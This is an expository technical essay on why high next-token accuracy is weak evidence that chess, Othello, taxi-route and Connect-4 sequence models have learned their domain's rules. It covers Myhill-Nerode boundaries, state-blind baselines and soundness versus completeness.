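# Why next-token accuracy can mislead about whether a generative model has learned its domain

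## Sequence models, hidden states and the next-token test

A generative sequence model takes a sequence of symbols and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. In language models, the symbols are pieces of words. Researchers have also trained such models on chess games, Othello games and taxi routes. The rules of these domains are fully known, so researchers can test whether a model has learned the rules or only patterns in its training data. A common test measures how often the model's top-ranked next symbol is one the rules allow. Trained models often score above 99 per cent, but this is weaker evidence of learning the rules than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictor for a simplified game of Connect-4 that ignores the board and still names a valid move in more than 99 per cent of states.

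### Tokens, states and valid continuations

Each symbol in a sequence is a token, such as a move in a game record or a turn in a set of driving directions. Here $s$ denotes the tokens so far, and $m(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $a$ as the next one. For any $s$, these probabilities add up to 1. To generate a sequence, a user picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of $s$ and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

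Most models in this line of research are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every list with information from the others, an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design and tested it on machine translation. In the versions that predict the next token, each position uses information only from itself and the positions before it.

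Suppose a driver in a city starts at a known corner and follows the tokens "north", "east", "north". Which tokens can come next depends on the corner the driver has reached. If the only streets leaving it run north and east, "north" and "east" are valid and "west" is not. The state is everything about the present situation that determines which continuations are valid. Here it is the current corner, plus the destination if the directions have to end with an "arrived" token at the right place. How the driver got there doesn't matter. On a street grid, "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the same corner, so exactly the same continuations are valid after both.

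A continuation of several tokens is valid if each token is valid given the tokens before it. Two corners may therefore allow the same next turns but different longer routes, for example if one of them has a dead end three blocks on.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, formalizes this picture. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule $\delta(q, a)$ that gives the next state when token $a$ follows state $q$. Invalid tokens lead to a reject state that no later token can leave, so a sequence is valid if it never reaches that state. Vafa and colleagues model their taxi data as a DFA. Their map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each labeled with a compass direction, and every sequence begins with the trip's origin and destination. Each state pairs the current intersection with the destination, and one extra state represents finished trips. That makes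 $4{,}580^2 + 1$ states, or about 21 million.

Chess and Othello fit the same scheme, since each has fixed rules and a finite number of positions. A chess state includes slightly more than the arrangement of the pieces, because the right to castle depends on earlier moves. In all these domains, the training data contain only tokens, and the states are hidden. For example, a record of a chess game lists the moves but doesn't show the board. The domain's world model is its true states and the rules for moving between them. Researchers also use the term for any internal version of these that a trained network may have.

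### Three scores under one name

People use "next-token accuracy" for three different measurements. Suppose the valid turns at some corner are north and east, and the taxi in the test record went east. The model gives north a probability of 0.6, east 0.3 and south 0.1.

Exact match measures whether the model's top-ranked token is the one that came next. Here it is not, so the model scores 0. Exact match is the usual measure of accuracy for language models, and it is often low for reasons that have little to do with competence. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured 56 per cent for GPT-3 on web text and 29 per cent for people who played a guessing game on the same dataset.

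The next-token test checks only whether the top-ranked token is valid. North is valid, so the model scores 1, even though the taxi went east and the model assigns a tenth of its probability to a street that does not exist.

Log-loss depends on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Here that probability is 0.3, so the log-loss is $-\log_2 0.3 \approx 1.74$ bits. The evaluator averages the log-loss over all positions, and raising 2 to the power of that average gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Standard training reduces log-loss without directly measuring validity.

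When moves are played at random, next-token accuracy and legal-move accuracy can differ widely. If players choose at random among eight legal moves, the best possible predictor gives each a probability of 1/8. It matches the actual move 12.5 per cent of the time and has a log-loss of 3 bits, but its top-ranked move is always legal. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of 25 million parameters that comes close to this. After training on random Othello games, it spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves and has a legal-move accuracy above 99 per cent.

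The argument about world models mainly concerns the next-token test. Exact match and log-loss both depend on the habits of the people who drive or play in a domain as well as on its rules, whereas validity seems to depend only on the rules. Vafa and colleagues support this intuition by proving that a model has recovered the whole DFA if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to all the valid next tokens and to no others. The next-token test checks much less, because it looks only at the top-ranked token at each position in the test set.

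### The chess test

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer with the GPT-2 small architecture (12 layers) from scratch on up to 200,000 good-quality games. They wrote each move as its starting square followed by its ending square, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 is "f1b5", and made every square a single token.

This notation lets an evaluator read the model's ordinary predictions as answers about the board. The evaluator feeds in a game so far, adds the starting square of a piece, and takes the ending square that the model ranks highest. In one example, the bishop on f1 can legally go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Predicting g1 would be an error about the type of piece, since bishops don't move sideways, while predicting g2 would be an error about where the pieces are, since white's own pawn occupies that square.

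The test set had 1,000 such prompts and excluded pawn moves. Each prompt came from 51 to 100 moves into a game whose opening sequence did not occur in the training data. The perplexities below were calculated on a separate set of complete games, with each whole move counted as one token.

| Training games | Legal ending square, piece actually moved | Legal ending square, another movable piece | Exact ending square | Perplexity per move |
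|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 26.7% | 23.6 |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 42.2% | 11.6 |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 52.0% | 7.7 |

The best model predicted a legal square almost every time and the player's actual square about half the time. A random choice among the legal squares would have matched the player's move in 19.6 per cent of cases, which means a piece had roughly five legal squares to move to.

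Toshniwal and colleagues concluded that transformers can learn to track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy, given enough training games. As a second kind of evidence for the tracking, they trained models on a variant of the data in which a random share of the moves included a letter for the type of piece. At test time they could then prompt a model with N, for example, and check whether it named the square of a knight. With 200,000 training games, such a model named a correct square for 100 per cent of the pieces about to move and for 99.6 per cent of other pieces.

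Two other results in the paper are weaker. Legality fell by about six points when the prompt named a piece other than the one the player moved. And when the researchers took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal squares, only 85.6 per cent were legal. Their explanation is that the model trained on real games, in which people make purposeful moves and leave most legal ones unplayed. That is reasonable, but it means the headline figure of 97.7 per cent describes the model's performance on the sort of move that people make, with the starting square already supplied.

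### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) moved the test to Othello, which has simpler rules but still far too many possible games to memorize. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can flip discs placed much earlier, so working out which moves are legal requires knowing the current colour of discs all over the board.

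Othello starts with four discs in the centre, which leaves 60 playable squares and a vocabulary of 60 tokens. Li and colleagues trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, separately on championship games and on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. The championship collection had about 140,000 games, of which they kept a fifth for validation. They then ran the next-token test at every step of games that were not in the training data. The top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the network trained on synthetic games, 5.17 per cent for the one trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

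To test whether the synthetic network had simply memorized its games, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of the game tree, and trained again on 20 million games from the rest of the tree. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. They inferred that memorizing sequences cannot explain the performance, which seems right, but the result does not show what does. The network might track the board, or it might use a collection of rules of thumb that usually land on a legal square, since these would also carry over to unfamiliar games.

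Li and colleagues also examined the network's internal activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some property, such as the colour of the disc on a given square, from those activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations carry that information, though Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that this does not establish whether the network uses it. From their probes and from experiments in which they edited the activations, Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board.

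The legal-move results have held up across architectures. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the test with seven language models, each with and without pretraining on text. All had error rates below 0.1 per cent when trained on the full synthetic set, compared with 3.3 to 13.7 per cent on the full championship set. This gap seems to come from the amount of training data rather than from any advantage of random play. When trained on 200,000 synthetic games, more than the whole championship collection, the models without pretraining got 13.6 to 21.2 per cent of moves wrong on synthetic test games. The same models, trained on the championship games, got 3.6 to 5.7 per cent wrong on championship test games.

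Yuan and Søgaard also asked for two moves in a row instead of one. Error rates rose even for models that had scored nearly perfectly on one move, reaching 2.8 to 6.2 per cent for the full synthetic set and 21.9 to 37.2 per cent for the championship set.

### What people hope the score means

Generative models now routinely score high on the next-token test. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models for *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. Those trained on 500,000 games made legal moves 94.65 to 96.71 per cent of the time, and those trained on 8 million or more did so 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. The taxi models of Vafa and colleagues named a legal turn nearly 100 per cent of the time. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) describe the possibility that entire world models emerge from training on sequences as one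 of the more exciting promises of transformers. They also point out that even a random guess is sometimes a legal turn on the streets of Manhattan.

Engineers build route planners today by mapping every street and intersection and running a search algorithm over the map. If a sequence model could recover the street map from records of trips, engineers would have a map without surveying the streets, and they could plan routes by predicting the next turn. Vafa and colleagues see the same hope behind the use of language models for proteins, genetics and chemistry. Researchers in those fields often want a model because they do not know all the rules, so they cannot check its predictions against the rules as they can in chess. A model that predicts well without having captured the rules could still be useful for familiar cases, but it would be a poor guide to how the domain works.

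## Why a guesser that ignores the board scores above 99 per cent

The Connect-4 predictor that ignores the board is the simplest example of a model that predicts well without capturing the rules. Vafa and colleagues call its game cumulative Connect-4. The game is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how often the predictor is right and explain why its score gives so little information about the board.

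### Cumulative Connect-4

In ordinary Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid with 6 rows and 7 columns. Each disc falls to the lowest free space in its column, and the first player to line up four of their own discs wins. The cumulative version keeps the seven columns but allows any number of rows, $n$. Nobody wins, and play continues until the board is full, which always takes $7n$ moves. Each token is a column number from 1 to 7, and a move is valid if that column still has a free space.

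The change makes the state much simpler. In the ordinary game, the colours of the discs matter because they determine whether someone has already won, and there are about 4.5 trillion possible positions. In the cumulative game, only the number of discs in each column affects which moves are valid. On a board with $n$ rows, each of the seven counts can be anything from 0 to $n$, so there are $(n+1)^7$ states, or 823,543 with six rows.

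The uniform guesser gives every column a probability of 1/7 after every sequence of moves, so it uses no information about the board. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the research, describes the result as a finding about a transformer. But the guesser is a thought experiment about the test, and Vafa and colleagues did not train a network on this game.

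### How often the guesser is right

If no column is full, every guess is valid. A column is full at only one of its $n+1$ possible counts, so the share of states with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^7.$$

With 1,000 rows, all seven columns are open in 99.3 per cent of states. Even when some are full, the guess may land on an open one. Averaged over all states, a guess has an $n/(n+1)$ chance of being valid, or 99.9 per cent with 1,000 rows. The guesser has no top-ranked token because all seven tie, but this average is the same however the evaluator breaks the tie, even if it always chooses column 1.

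These figures count every possible state once, which a test set of real games would not do. Most possible states have a board that is about half full, because more combinations of column counts produce a half-full board than a nearly empty or nearly full one. But a game passes through every stage once, including the final moves, when several columns are full.

The correction is easy to calculate if the players choose at random among the open columns. At the moment one column fills up, the expected number of free spaces in any other column is $n\binom{2n}{n}/4^n$. There are six other columns, so on average a column is open for $7n - 6n\binom{2n}{n}/4^n$ of the game's $7n$ moves. Dividing by $7n$ gives the guesser's average score over the positions in such games:

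$$1 - \frac{6}{7}\binom{2n}{n}\frac{1}{4^n}.$$

| Rows | States with no full column | Valid guesses, all states counted equally | Valid guesses, positions in random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34.0% | 85.7% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.5% |

So the guesser's error rate on the tallest board is about fifteen times higher in random games than across all states. The score is still high, but it depends on how the evaluator picks the positions.

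The example also depends on the height of the board. On a board of the usual size, the guesser makes an invalid move in one position out of five or seven, so its score would not suggest that it had learned the game. It approaches a perfect score only when the columns are so tall that they rarely fill up. The example therefore cannot show that 99 per cent is unimpressive in chess or on the streets of Manhattan, where the rules exclude far more moves. An evaluator has to calculate a separate baseline for each domain.

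### When next-token prediction is enough

The next-token test does have a theoretical basis, because Vafa and colleagues proved that exact next-token prediction amounts to recovering the whole automaton. The proof compares two sets of continuations. For a state $q$, let $L^W(q)$ be the set of continuations of any length that are valid from $q$. For a sequence $s$, let $L^m(s)$ be the set of continuations the model can generate after $s$, meaning those in which every token has positive probability given the tokens before it.

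The model recovers the DFA if $L^m(s) = L^W(q)$ for every valid state $q$ and every sequence $s$ that leads to it. The model satisfies exact next-token prediction if, for all the same states and sequences and for every token $a$,

$$m(a \mid s) > 0 \iff \delta(q, a) \neq q_{\text{reject}}.$$

In words, a token has positive probability if and only if it is valid. The proposition is that these two conditions are equivalent.

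A model that can generate exactly the valid continuations of every length can also generate exactly those of length one, which is exact next-token prediction.

For the other direction, assume exact next-token prediction and take any continuation $a_1 a_2 \ldots a_k$ of a valid sequence $s$. If the continuation is valid, then $a_1$ is valid after $s$ and has positive probability. The sequence $s a_1$ is therefore valid, so by the same argument $a_2$ has positive probability. Repeating this up to $a_k$ shows that the model can generate the whole continuation. If the continuation is invalid, it contains a first invalid token. Everything before that token forms a valid sequence, so the model gives the token zero probability and cannot generate the continuation.

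The argument applies the assumption after every valid sequence, including sequences that nobody has played. It also needs both halves of "if and only if". The guesser satisfies one half, called completeness, because it gives positive probability to every valid move and so can produce every valid game. But it also gives positive probability to moves in full columns, so it lacks the other half, soundness.

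Balogh and Jelasity define soundness for a model together with a decoding policy, the rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities. The pair is sound if, after every valid sequence that has a valid continuation, it picks a valid token. A model can be sound but far from complete. Suppose a model puts all its probability on the emptiest column, taking the leftmost if there is a tie. It never makes an invalid move, because the emptiest column has room until the board is full, but from an empty board it can produce only one game.

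The next-token test partially checks soundness and gives no information about completeness. Leaving out completeness may be a small loss because, according to Balogh and Jelasity, theoretical results leave room to hope for "soundness at best" from models trained on samples. Their definition covers more domains than the proposition does because it requires only a rule that lists the valid next tokens after any sequence, while the proposition assumes a finite number of states.

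A trained network normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it can't meet the "exact" condition as stated. Vafa and colleagues therefore choose a small threshold, 0.01 in their main experiments, and treat any token below it as one that the model rejects. The proof still works with this threshold in place of zero. The guesser still fails the condition, because it gives every move a probability of 1/7, which is well above 0.01, and so accepts them all.

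### Why nearly exact is not nearly recovered

The next-token score is an average over single moves, whereas recovery of the automaton concerns whole continuations, and the two can move in opposite directions. As the guesser shows, the proposition does not imply that a model with 99.9 per cent of its next tokens right has recovered 99.9 per cent of the automaton.

Consider an empty board with six rows. Any sequence of up to six moves is valid, so at these lengths the guesser, which accepts everything, agrees completely with the rules. At seven moves it is wrong about only 7 of the 823,543 possible sequences, the ones that put every disc in the same column. At 42 moves, the length of a full game, a sequence is valid only if it contains each column number exactly six times. In general, the share of sequences of length $7n$ that are valid games is

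$$\frac{(7n)!}{(n!)^7 \, 7^{7n}}.$$

For six rows this is about 1 in 22,000, which is also the chance that 42 moves sampled from the guesser form a valid game. For 1,000 rows the chance is about 1 in 94 billion. Making the board taller raises the guesser's next-token score from 85.7 to 99.9 per cent but makes it far less likely to produce a valid game.

One could rightly object that small errors always add up over a long sequence, even in a model that knows the board. Imagine a second model that tracks every column perfectly but picks an invalid move at random one time in a thousand, whether or not a column is full (perhaps by producing a token outside the seven). It would complete a game of 7,000 moves only about once in 1,100 attempts.

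But the two models fail in different positions. The second model's errors have nothing to do with the board, and correcting them would leave a perfect player. The guesser makes errors only when a column is full, which is the only time the right answer depends on the board. Both models score 99.9 per cent on next-token accuracy when all states count equally, so an evaluator cannot tell from the score alone which one is being tested.

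### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

A better test has to find the places where the state makes a difference. Vafa and colleagues take the idea from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about automata that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s.

The theorem applies to a set of valid sequences, called a language, and determines when two histories need different states. Trevisan and Williams (2017), in *Notes on State Minimization*, call two sequences $x$ and $y$ distinguishable if there is some continuation $z$ such that exactly one of $xz$ and $yz$ is in the language. One of their examples is the language of binary strings with a 1 in the second-to-last position. The strings 00 and 01 are both outside it, but appending a 0 to each gives 000, which is still outside, and 010, which is inside. So 00 and 01 are distinguishable, and any automaton for this language has to put them in different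 states.

Two sequences belong to the same group if no continuation can distinguish them. The binary example has four groups, one for each possible pair of final symbols. The Myhill-Nerode theorem states that a DFA for a language exists if and only if the number of groups is finite, and that the smallest such DFA has exactly one state for each group.

The proof has two parts. First, an automaton that reaches the same state after two histories must treat all later tokens the same way, so distinguishable histories need separate states, and the automaton needs at least as many states as there are groups. Second, that many states are enough, because one can build an automaton whose states are the groups, where token $a$ leads from the group of $x$ to the group of $xa$.

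This makes precise the idea that a state is whatever determines the valid continuations. In cumulative Connect-4, the histories "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same counts and have the same future, so they belong to one state. The theorem also implies that an evaluator should leave out details that don't affect the valid continuations, such as the colour of each disc. An automaton that recorded every disc's colour would accept the right sequences, but many pairs of its states would have identical futures, and no test based on continuations could tell whether a model distinguished them. Different states are guaranteed to have different futures only in the smallest automaton, which merges all such duplicates.

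### How far ahead a test has to look

The theorem guarantees that some continuation separates any two states of the smallest automaton, but that continuation may be long. Trevisan and Williams explain how to find the necessary length. Two states are equivalent for length $k$ if they accept the same continuations of up to $k$ tokens. One starts at length zero and splits the states into finer and finer groups. Two states stay together at length $k$ if they were together at length $k-1$ and every token takes them to two states that were also together at length $k-1$. Once a step produces no new split, no later step will, and an automaton with $|Q|$ states reaches this point after at most $|Q|-1$ steps.

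In cumulative Connect-4, two states are equivalent for length $k$ if each column has either the same number of free spaces in both states or at least $k$ free spaces in both. The states therefore fall into $(k+1)^7$ groups. On the six-row board, there are 128 groups at length one, 2,187 at length two and 16,384 at length three. Each of the 823,543 states has its own group only at length six.

The next-token test examines sequences of length one. The 128 groups at this length correspond to the possible sets of full columns, and the largest contains all 279,936 states in which no column is full. A board with 1,000 rows has about $10^{21}$ states but still only 128 groups at length one. Even a correct list of the valid next moves therefore reveals very little about which state a model is tracking.

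This is compatible with the proposition about exact prediction. To identify the full columns after every possible sequence, a model has to track the count for each column. But the information about those counts is spread over an enormous number of positions, most of which will never appear in a test set.

### Interior and boundary

Vafa and colleagues use two definitions to describe how much a pair of states has in common. The Myhill-Nerode interior of states $q_1$ and $q_2$ is the set of continuations that are valid from both:

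$$\text{MNI}(q_1, q_2) = L^W(q_1) \cap L^W(q_2).$$

A continuation belongs to the Myhill-Nerode boundary if it is valid from $q_1$ and becomes invalid from $q_2$ only at its last token. If $a_1 \ldots a_k$ is in the boundary, every shorter prefix $a_1 \ldots a_j$ is in the interior. Boundary continuations can differ in length, but none of them can lose its last token and still distinguish the states. The order of the states matters, because the boundary from $q_2$ to $q_1$ contains different sequences.

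On a board with two columns and three rows, a single move in column 1 gives the state (1,0), with one disc in the first column, and a single move in column 2 gives (0,1). From (1,0) there is room for two more discs in column 1 and three in column 2, while from (0,1) there is room for three in column 1 and two in column 2.

| Length | Continuations valid from both states | Boundary: valid from (1,0), invalid from (0,1) at the last move |
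|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none |
| 2 | 4 | none |
| 3 | 6 | 2-2-2 |
| 4 | 6 | 1-2-2-2, 2-1-2-2, 2-2-1-2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1-1-2-2-2, 1-2-1-2-2, 1-2-2-1-2, 2-1-1-2-2, 2-1-2-1-2, 2-2-1-1-2 |

Both states allow every continuation for the first two moves, so a test of the next one or two tokens cannot distinguish them. The shortest continuation that can is 2-2-2, which fills column 2 after the history "1" but would put a fourth disc in a column with three spaces after the history "2". The boundary has ten sequences, and each ends with the third disc in column 2. The sequence 2-2-2-1 is also valid only from (1,0), but it is not in the boundary because its first three moves already distinguish the states.

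Even at the right length, a distinguishing sequence can be hard to find. Seven continuations of length three are valid from (1,0), and six of them are also valid from (0,1). An evaluator who picked one of the seven at random would usually learn nothing about whether the model distinguishes (1,0) from (0,1).

With seven columns, the interior becomes very large. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two boards that have the same valid next moves. Sequences in their boundary range from 4 to 30 moves. The paper gives the number of shared sequences of length 29 as about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$, but this cannot be right, since only $7^{29}$, or about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$, sequences of that length exist.

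The two boundary lengths imply a much lower limit. If the longest boundary sequence has 30 moves, then 29 moves use up all the space that the boards have in common. If the shortest has 4, one column has exactly three of those shared spaces. The number of possible orders is greatest when the other 26 spaces are spread as evenly as possible over the remaining six columns, which gives

$$\frac{29!}{3! \, (4!)^4 \, (5!)^2} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{20}.$$

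The corrected number still supports the paper's point. An evaluator could try hundreds of billions of billions of 29-move continuations without finding any difference between the boards, although a well-chosen sequence of four moves would reveal one.

On the board with 1,000 rows, where the guesser does best, most pairs of states are even harder to separate. Two states picked at random have only a 1.4 per cent chance of differing in their valid next moves, and the shortest continuation that distinguishes them averages about 67 moves. The guesser accepts every continuation, so it accepts this one after both histories, and a single sequence from the boundary is enough to reveal its error. Vafa and colleagues based their compression and distinction scores on such comparisons.

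## How to check a next-token score against models that track nothing

Before comparing continuations, an evaluator can run some easier checks on the next-token score. The most useful is to calculate what a predictor that tracks nothing would score on the same test. Sometimes it would score 100 per cent, in which case a high score is no evidence that a model tracks the state.

### Stating what the score measures

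A score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it measures exact match, validity or log-loss, and whether it counts tokens or whole moves. In chess notation with two tokens per move, a perplexity of 3 per token is about 9 per move. Balogh and Jelasity report perplexity per token, while Toshniwal and colleagues report it per move, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Rounding can also hide errors. Vafa and colleagues give the next-token score of their taxi models as 1.00 but add that no model was perfect. A score that rounds to 1.00 could mean as many as one error in every 200 predictions. A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), gives conflicting rates of legal predictions for five types of network trained on Othello. The main text puts the rate at about 90 per cent, but the detailed results list 99.2 to 99.9 per cent,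 which would make the error rate at least twelve times lower.

### Baselines for a walk along a line

The same paper includes a domain simple enough to work out every baseline by hand. A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and at each step moves left, stays or moves right. The only invalid moves are left at position 1 and right at position 5. Vafa and colleagues generated sequences of 100 moves, choosing each move uniformly at random from the valid ones. All five types of network scored 1.00 on the next-token test, although fine-tuning later revealed clear differences between them.

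A predictor that always chooses "stay" also scores 100 per cent. Removing "stay" from the test would not help much, because a predictor could remember only whether the last step went left or right and choose the opposite. That move is always valid, since the walker can go back the way it came. This predictor needs only one bit of memory, which is not enough to tell five positions apart.

The uniform guesser does worse here than it did in cumulative Connect-4. In the long run, the walk visits each position in proportion to the number of valid moves there, so the five positions have weights of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 2. The guesser is right two-thirds of the time at the ends and always right in the middle. Its score is therefore

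$$\frac{4}{13}\cdot\frac{2}{3} + \frac{9}{13} = \frac{35}{39} \approx 89.7\%.$$

The table compares these predictors with one that tracks the position. The "whole valid set" column gives the share of positions where the predictor assigns non-negligible probability to every valid token and to no others.

| Predictor | Top token valid, all positions | Top token valid, ends only | Whole valid set correct | Log-loss (bits) |
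|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "right" | 84.6% | 50.0% | 0% | infinite |
| Uniform guesser | 89.7% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 1.585 |
| Always "stay" | 100% | 100% | 0% | infinite |
| Opposite of the last step | 100% | 100% | 0% | infinite |
| Overall token frequencies | 100% | 100% | 69.2% | 1.577 |
| Knows the position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.405 |

The predictor based on token frequencies is the most realistic of those that ignore the state. "Stay" makes up 5/13 of the tokens in such walks, and "left" and "right" make up 4/13 each. A network that had learned only how common each token is would rank "stay" first everywhere and get a perfect score.

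In other domains, an evaluator can run the same kinds of predictor on the test sequences and report the best result. A predictor that uses only the last few tokens is a useful one to include, because short-range patterns can produce many valid moves without tracking the state.

### Why an untrained network is too weak a baseline

Researchers often compare a trained model with an untrained one. The untrained transformer in the taxi experiments scored 3 per cent, and Li and colleagues' untrained Othello network was right less than 7 per cent of the time. These comparisons show that training achieved something, but an untrained network is much easier to beat than a predictor that has learned only how common each token is, because it has not learned even that.

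For Manhattan, guessing uniformly among the eight compass directions is a better baseline than the untrained network. An average of 2.15 streets leave each intersection on the taxi map, so if we count all intersections equally, such a guess is valid roughly 27 per cent of the time, nine times as often as the network's choice. Repeating the previous direction would probably do better still, since most streets continue past the next corner.

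One way to use a baseline is to calculate how much of the remaining gap the model has closed:

$$\frac{\text{model's score} - \text{baseline score}}{100\% - \text{baseline score}}.$$

On the taxi data, where the baseline is 27 per cent, a model that scores 99 per cent has closed almost 99 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. In random games of cumulative Connect-4 with 1,000 rows, the guesser scores 98.5 per cent, so a model that scores 99 per cent has closed only a third of the gap.

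The comparison can also favour a model. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets and measured an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Planets move very little between observations, so a predictor that assumes each planet stays where it was would also have a high $R^2$, about 0.998 relative to the average position in each orbit, based on the errors in the paper. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than that predictor's at one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps, so it had learned how the planets move. Vafa and colleagues used fine-tuning to investigate separately whether it had learned the laws behind the motion.

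### Scoring the positions where the state matters

An average over all positions can hide failures at the few positions where the state matters. To expose these failures, the evaluator can run the state-blind baseline over the test set and report the model's score on only the cases the baseline gets wrong. If the baseline gets nothing wrong, as with "stay" on the line walk, the next-token test cannot detect a failure to track the state, so the evaluator needs another test.

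The end of a chess game is a good example because it happens once per game and so has little effect on the average. After checkmate there is no legal move, so the model should produce a token that ends the game. Balogh and Jelasity tested their models on 10,000 games that ended in checkmate and 1,000 that ended in stalemate. A model succeeded on a game if it predicted the end after the final move and not before. The models with ordinary next-token training succeeded on 3.9 to 68.1 per cent of games. The one trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess made legal moves 99.85 per cent of the time but succeeded on only 31.2 per cent of games.

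This criterion is strict, because a single premature ending counts as a failure. Human players also often resign before checkmate, so a model trained on their games may learn to end games early. But resignation cannot fully explain the failures. Karvonen generated the Stockfish dataset with a chess engine, and every game in it ended according to the rules, yet the model trained on it met the criterion in only 25.1 per cent of games.

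### Soundness and completeness

Testing the whole set of valid tokens prevents a model from passing by predicting one safe token at each position. The evaluator lists the tokens to which the model gives more than some small probability at each position and compares them with the valid ones. Listing an invalid token is a failure of soundness, and omitting a valid one is a failure of completeness. It is best to report the two separately. On the line walk, the "stay" predictor lists only valid tokens, but on average it lists just 38 per cent of them. It can produce only one of about $2.8 \times 10^{43}$ valid walks of 100 moves. The uniform guesser lists every valid token but also lists invalid ones, as it did in Connect-4.

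Completeness is harder to judge when the training data come from skilled players, who leave most legal moves unplayed. Balogh and Jelasity point out that ordinary next-token training on such games gives a model no way to tell illegal moves from bad ones. In some of their experiments, they instead trained models to spread probability evenly over all legal moves.

Two theoretical results explain why Balogh and Jelasity hope only for soundness. In 1967, Mark Gold studied a learner that has a list of candidate languages and sees only valid sequences from one of them, in an order chosen by an adversary. After each sequence, the learner guesses which language the sequences come from, and it succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on. Gold proved that no learner can succeed for every language that a finite automaton can define.

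Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, explain the difficulty with sets of integers. In a simplified version of their example, a learner must identify an unknown set that is either all the integers or all those from some starting point upwards. An adversary lists 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from 0 up", which it must eventually do because that might be true. The adversary then adds −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up", then adds −2, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary lists every integer, so the right answer is "all the integers", but the learner makes infinitely many wrong guesses.

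Producing a valid new number is easy in this example, because the learner can add 1 to the largest number so far. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can do something similar for any countable list of infinite languages. After finitely many examples, it can produce new valid sequences forever without another mistake. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why the learner can't simply generate from the first language on the list that fits the examples. If that language contains the true one and more besides, no valid example will ever rule it out, so the learner never moves on to another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead keeps narrowing what it generates. It eventually produces only valid sequences, but these may be only a small part of the true language.

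These theorems show that learning to produce valid sequences is in general easier than learning the rules, so a model's valid output is weak evidence that it has learned them. They don't show that a chess model has to be incomplete. Gold's learner faces an adversary, whereas a model trained on random games also gets statistical evidence. If players choose uniformly among legal moves, a move that never appears in thousands of similar positions is probably illegal.

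### From single tokens to whole sequences

Users usually need a whole valid route or game, so it helps to convert the per-token score into the share of whole sequences that would be valid. If errors were independent and each token were valid with probability $p$, a sequence of $n$ tokens would be valid with probability $p^n$. For sequences of 100 tokens, only 37 per cent would be valid if $p$ were 99 per cent, and 90 per cent would be valid if $p$ were 99.9 per cent. For 99 per cent to be valid, $p$ would have to be about 99.99 per cent.

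A whole-route score can also be converted into a per-token score. The taxi models of Vafa and colleagues produced valid routes for 96 to 99 per cent of new trips, and their training sequences averaged 41 to 55 tokens. For a 50-token route, those rates correspond to per-token scores of 99.92 to 99.98 per cent. The error rates at the two ends of that range differ by a factor of four, but both scores round to 1.00.

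Errors are rarely independent, however, because they depend on the state, and neighbouring positions have similar states. On the line walk, the formula predicts that the uniform guesser will produce a valid walk of 100 moves once in 50,000 attempts. The exact figure is about once in 18,600. A walk that has avoided errors so far has probably spent more time in the middle, where the guesser cannot make an error.

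In chess, the conversion underestimates errors instead. Balogh and Jelasity let a model play both sides from openings in its training data and corrected any illegal moves by white. The model trained on 10 million random games made legal moves 99.86 per cent of the time on ordinary test games. Its own games continued for about 47 moves on average, half of them black's, so if errors were independent, black would make an illegal move in about 3 per cent of games. Black actually made one in 6.0 per cent, and in another 11.2 per cent the model wrongly ended the game. The conversion is therefore only a first estimate, and the better check is to generate whole sequences and count the valid ones.

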